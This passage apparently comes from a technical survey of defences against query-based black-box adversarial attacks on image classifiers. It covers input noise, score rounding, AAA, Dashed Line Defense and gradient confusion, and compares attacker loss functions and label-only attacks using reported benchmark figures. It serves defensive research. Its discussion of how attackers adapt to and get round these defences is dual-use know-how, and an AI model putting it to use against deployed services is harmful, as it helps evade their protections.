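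Byun, Go and Kim (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, claimed that even a little noise neutralises most query-based attacks. Qin and colleagues consider this too optimistic because attackers can take larger steps. On CIFAR-10, NES almost never failed when the noise size ν and the attacker's step size μ were both 0.01. But larger steps make the gradient estimate less accurate. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

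The noise also lowers accuracy. With ν = 0.02, a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 74.9% to 73.0%. The same noise raised the failure rate of the Bandits attack from 2% to 53.6%, but that of Square Attack only from 0% to 10.1%. Qin and colleagues had tuned both attacks against the defence.

They give the margin as the attacker's loss and do not compare it with others, but an attacker facing input noise has little reason to switch to another loss. With two classes, the margin, cross-entropy and the true-class probability all depend on the same gap between two logits. The noise changes that gap before the attacker computes the loss, so random search makes the same mistakes with all three.

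When a defence adds noise to the logits, cross-entropy has an advantage over the margin loss if several rival classes share the remaining probability. Cross-entropy partly averages out the separate noise on those classes, while the margin loss uses only the rival with the highest noisy logit. The advantage is probably small, since noise on the true class's logit affects both losses.

### Rounding and truncation

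Rounding produces ties instead of random errors. Suppose a service with two classes returns probabilities to two decimals. It returns (1.00, 0.00) until the true-class probability drops below 0.995, a logit margin of about 5.3. Until then, every loss stays constant, as it would if the service returned only labels. Near the decision boundary, rounding hardly matters, because a change of 0.01 in probability corresponds to only 0.04 in the logit margin.

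With more than two classes, rounding gives two queries the same loss less often under the margin than under cross-entropy. If the rounded probabilities go from (0.62, 0.30, 0.08) to (0.62, 0.34, 0.04), the margin falls from 0.32 to 0.28, but any loss that uses only the true-class probability, such as untargeted cross-entropy, stays the same. In targeted attacks, the main advantage of cross-entropy is its sensitivity to small target probabilities. Rounding removes it, since 0.001 and 0.004 both become 0.00.

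If a service truncates its list of scores to the top label and its probability, an untargeted attacker can still compute cross-entropy, because the true class stays on top until the attack succeeds. Computing the margin also requires the second-highest score, and computing EMD with unequal costs requires all the scores. A targeted attacker can't see the target class's score when that class drops off the list, which helps explain why Ilyas and colleagues needed more queries with partial information.

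None of the four main defence papers in this section includes rounding in its comparisons, so it remains unclear how much rounding affects real attacks.

### Reversing the margin

A defender can also mislead the attacker without any randomness. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, rewrite the logits so that the margin runs backwards over short stretches. Their defence, AAA, divides the possible values of the logit margin m into intervals of length τ. The midpoint of the interval that contains m is

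c = (⌊m/τ⌋ + ½)τ

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The basic version of AAA reports 2c − m, the mirror image of m around the midpoint. With τ = 6, the setting in the paper, a margin between 0 and 6 becomes 6 − m. It stays positive, so the label doesn't change.

This invented two-class example omits a further adjustment that AAA makes to the confidence. The attacker has an image with a true margin of 4.0 and tries two candidates.

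| Image | True margin | Reported margin | True cross-entropy | Reported cross-entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.018 | 0.127 | Correct |
| Candidate A | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.030 | 0.079 | Correct |
| Candidate B | −0.5 | −5.5 | 0.974 | 5.504 | Wrong |

Candidate A is closer to the boundary than the current image, but its reported margin is higher and its reported cross-entropy is lower, so an attacker using either loss rejects it. The reported true-class probability rises from 0.881 to 0.924, so an attacker using the Hamming relaxation or EMD with equal costs makes the same mistake. Label accuracy is 1 for both images, so it can't distinguish them. Candidate B counts as a success under every loss, but a search that moves in small steps from 4.0 rarely reaches it.

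Attackers can also get stuck after making real progress. If the true margin falls from 6.1 to 5.9, the reported margin drops from 11.9 to 0.1. The attacker accepts this step, but any further small decrease in the true margin raises the reported margin.

AAA also calibrates the scores, bringing the reported confidence closer to how often the model is right. It searches for logits that balance this aim against the false margin. On a CIFAR-10 network, calibration error fell from 3.52% to 2.46%, so by this measure the altered scores were better for users than the originals.

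Chen and colleagues attacked that network with Square Attack, allowing changes of up to 8 out of 255 per pixel value. Without a defence, accuracy fell from 94.78% to 39.38% after 100 queries and 0.09% after 2,500. With AAA, it was 81.36% after 100 queries and 80.59% after 2,500. The extra 2,400 queries lowered accuracy by only 0.77 percentage points, as one would expect if the search was stuck. With input noise as the defence, accuracy was 49.15% after 2,500 queries.

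### Dashed Line Defense

AAA's regular pattern is a weakness because attackers can adapt their search to it. *Dashed Line Defense* (February 2026) found that the basic version of AAA lost most of its protection against attackers who did this, while the paper's own method lost much less.

Dashed Line Defense (DLD) also divides the margin into intervals, but within each interval the reported value jumps between two lines. With the paper's settings, a true margin m between 0 and 6 is reported as either 1.8 + 0.7m or 1.8 − 0.3m, and the defence switches between the lines every 0.12 in m. As the true margin falls, the upper line falls too, as an undefended score would, while the lower line rises.

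Suppose the attacker's best image has a true margin of 3.9, which DLD reports as 4.53. A candidate at 3.8 falls on the lower line and is reported as 0.66, so the attacker accepts it. The attacker then rejects better candidates at 3.65 and 3.5, which are reported as 4.36 and 0.75, and accepts a worse one at 4.0, which is reported as 0.60. From any point on the lower line, every better candidate in the same interval looks worse, whichever line it falls on.

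The paper proves a limit on ordinary attacks for a randomised version of DLD. If the upper line applies with probability q and no single step changes the margin by more than e, the attack succeeds with probability at most

q^⌊(τ − e)/e⌋

even with unlimited queries. For q = ½, τ = 6 and e = 1, this is 1 in 32. The proof assumes that the image starts with a margin of at least τ, so it gives no guarantee for images that start closer to the boundary.

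The experiments used Square Attack on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each network, with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The table gives the remaining accuracy, in percent, after the ordinary version of the attack.

| Defence | WideResNet-50 | RegNet-Y | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 73.0 |
| AAA, basic version | 73.4 | 79.9 | 91.9 |
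| DLD | 72.3 | 76.4 | 91.0 |

DLD is slightly weaker than AAA here. Its advantage is against attackers who adapt.

### Gradient confusion

AAA and DLD apply a fixed rule to the margin. The defence that Javeri and colleagues published in October 2026 instead uses the network's own derivatives to choose misleading probabilities for each image. Let f be the gap between the two highest true probabilities and f̃ the same gap in the reported ones. The defender looks for reported probabilities p̃ that minimise

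⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩ subject to Σ|pᵢ − p̃ᵢ| ≤ 0.5

where the gradients are with respect to the image. The inner product is negative when the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. Solving this exactly is difficult because f̃ depends on how the reported probabilities change from one image to the next, so the method uses an approximation. If the top label changes, the defender corrects it afterwards. The computation adds about 15% to the time each answer takes.

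Javeri and colleagues show that if the angle between the gradients is θ, a very small random step gives the attacker the wrong sign with probability at least θ/180°. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the angle averaged about 25° to 28° during Square Attack, which implies an error rate of around 15%. That seems too low to stop a random search. Under a smoother version of AAA, the angle averaged only 8° to 10°, yet that defence also blocked more than half of the attacks, so the angle alone can't explain why the attacks fail.

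On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and 1,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded on 99.4% of images without a defence, 80.5% with input noise, 64.1% with noise on the logits, 47.3% with random logit scaling, 43.4% with AAA and 30.7% with gradient confusion. The successful attacks on gradient confusion took only 11 queries on average, so most ended before the loss had much chance to guide the search. On an ImageNet vision transformer, however, Square Attack succeeded on more images with gradient confusion (33.8%) than with AAA (26.7%).

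The defence makes confidence scores less accurate. On ImageNet, the absolute changes in the class probabilities summed to 0.58 on average, about twice as much as with AAA, so the defence moved an average of 29% of the probability from some classes to others. The 0.58 average exceeds the limit of 0.5 in the optimisation problem, perhaps because the method rescales the probabilities afterwards.

### Whether the ranking of losses changes

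*Dashed Line Defense* tested only the margin loss. Javeri and colleagues give the gap between the top two probabilities as the attacker's loss and do not compare alternatives. The only comparison of losses is in an appendix by Chen and colleagues, who ran Square Attack with three losses on two adversarially trained networks. The table shows accuracy in percent after 2,500 queries, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

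| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with AAA | ImageNet | ImageNet with AAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of logits | 69.67 | 82.92 | 51.12 | 59.73 |
| Margin of probabilities | 69.38 | 82.67 | 50.59 | 57.88 |
| Cross-entropy | 71.17 | 82.57 | 52.84 | 58.01 |

Without AAA, cross-entropy was the weakest loss on both networks, by about 1.5 to 2 points. With AAA, the margin of logits was the weakest. The differences were small, especially on CIFAR-10, where all three losses were within 0.35 points of one another. On ImageNet, the margin of logits was 1.7 points behind cross-entropy, or about 17 of the 1,000 images.

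The change in order has a plausible cause. AAA reverses the margin of logits but tries to keep the top probability accurate, and cross-entropy depends on the top probability as long as the predicted label is correct. With ten classes, AAA can partly do both. Suppose the true margin falls from 3 to 2 and only two classes have non-negligible probability, so the true-class probability falls from 0.953 to 0.881. AAA can report both a false margin of 4 and the accurate probability of 0.881 by giving the runner-up 0.016 and each of the other eight classes about 0.013. An attacker using the margin would reject this step, while one using cross-entropy would accept it.

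At other points the two aims conflict. For example, with a margin of 2, the true-class probability cannot exceed 0.881. This could explain why AAA still protects well against cross-entropy.

DLD limits such differences because it changes only the highest score. If the other classes' logits stay about the same between two queries, cross-entropy rises exactly when the reported margin falls, so DLD misleads the attacker in the same way under either loss. Gradient confusion's effect on different losses is harder to predict, because the defence optimises against one particular loss and can change many probabilities at once.

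### Falling back on labels

If a defence never changes the top label, it doesn't change a loss computed only from that label. A label-only attack with the same random draws therefore succeeds after the same number of queries as it would without the defence. Since an attacker can always ignore the scores, this kind of defence can't force an attacker to use more queries than returning only labels would. Its advantage over returning only labels is that users still get a confidence score.

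The argument applies fully to DLD and gradient confusion, and *Dashed Line Defense* notes that DLD neither helps nor hurts against label-only attacks. It applies almost fully to AAA, which changed the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network by 0.06 points. It doesn't apply to input noise, which can change the label of an image near the boundary. Rounding preserves the label only if the service returns it separately, because scores of 0.504 and 0.496 both round to 0.50.

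How much less effective an attack becomes when it ignores the scores depends on the size of the allowed perturbation. Chen and colleagues ran RamBoAttack, a label-only attack, on the undefended CIFAR-10 network with 2,500 queries. AAA changes almost no labels, so the results should be nearly the same on the defended network. The table again gives the remaining accuracy in percent.

| L2 limit | Square Attack, no defence | Square Attack, AAA | RamBoAttack, no defence |
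|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.75 | 92.63 | 94.78 |
| 1.0 | 2.22 | 90.01 | 94.74 |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 82.38 | 94.10 |
| 2.0 | 0.02 | 72.99 | 69.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.01 | 63.46 | 10.38 |

Up to a limit of 1.5, an attack that uses the misleading scores still works better than one that uses only labels. The two are about equal at 2.0, and the label-only attack is far stronger at 2.5.

Newer attacks weaken the argument by Chen and colleagues that label-only attacks need too many queries to be a practical threat. With an L∞ limit of 0.05 on ImageNet, the label-only attack ADBA averaged 198 to 686 queries, depending on the network. Under the same limit, Square Attack on an undefended ResNet-50 averaged 134 queries per success in tests by Javeri and colleagues. An attacker who sees only labels would therefore need roughly 1.5 to 5 times as many queries as one who sees unaltered scores. The comparison is rough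 because the two studies used different images and query limits, but the ratio is far below the one that Ilyas and colleagues found in 2018.

An attacker seeking a universal perturbation may lose almost nothing by using labels instead of scores. In the August preprint of *Decision-BADGE*, the label-based attack did almost as well as the score-based one with the same number of queries, and a defence that preserves every label would leave the label-based result unchanged.
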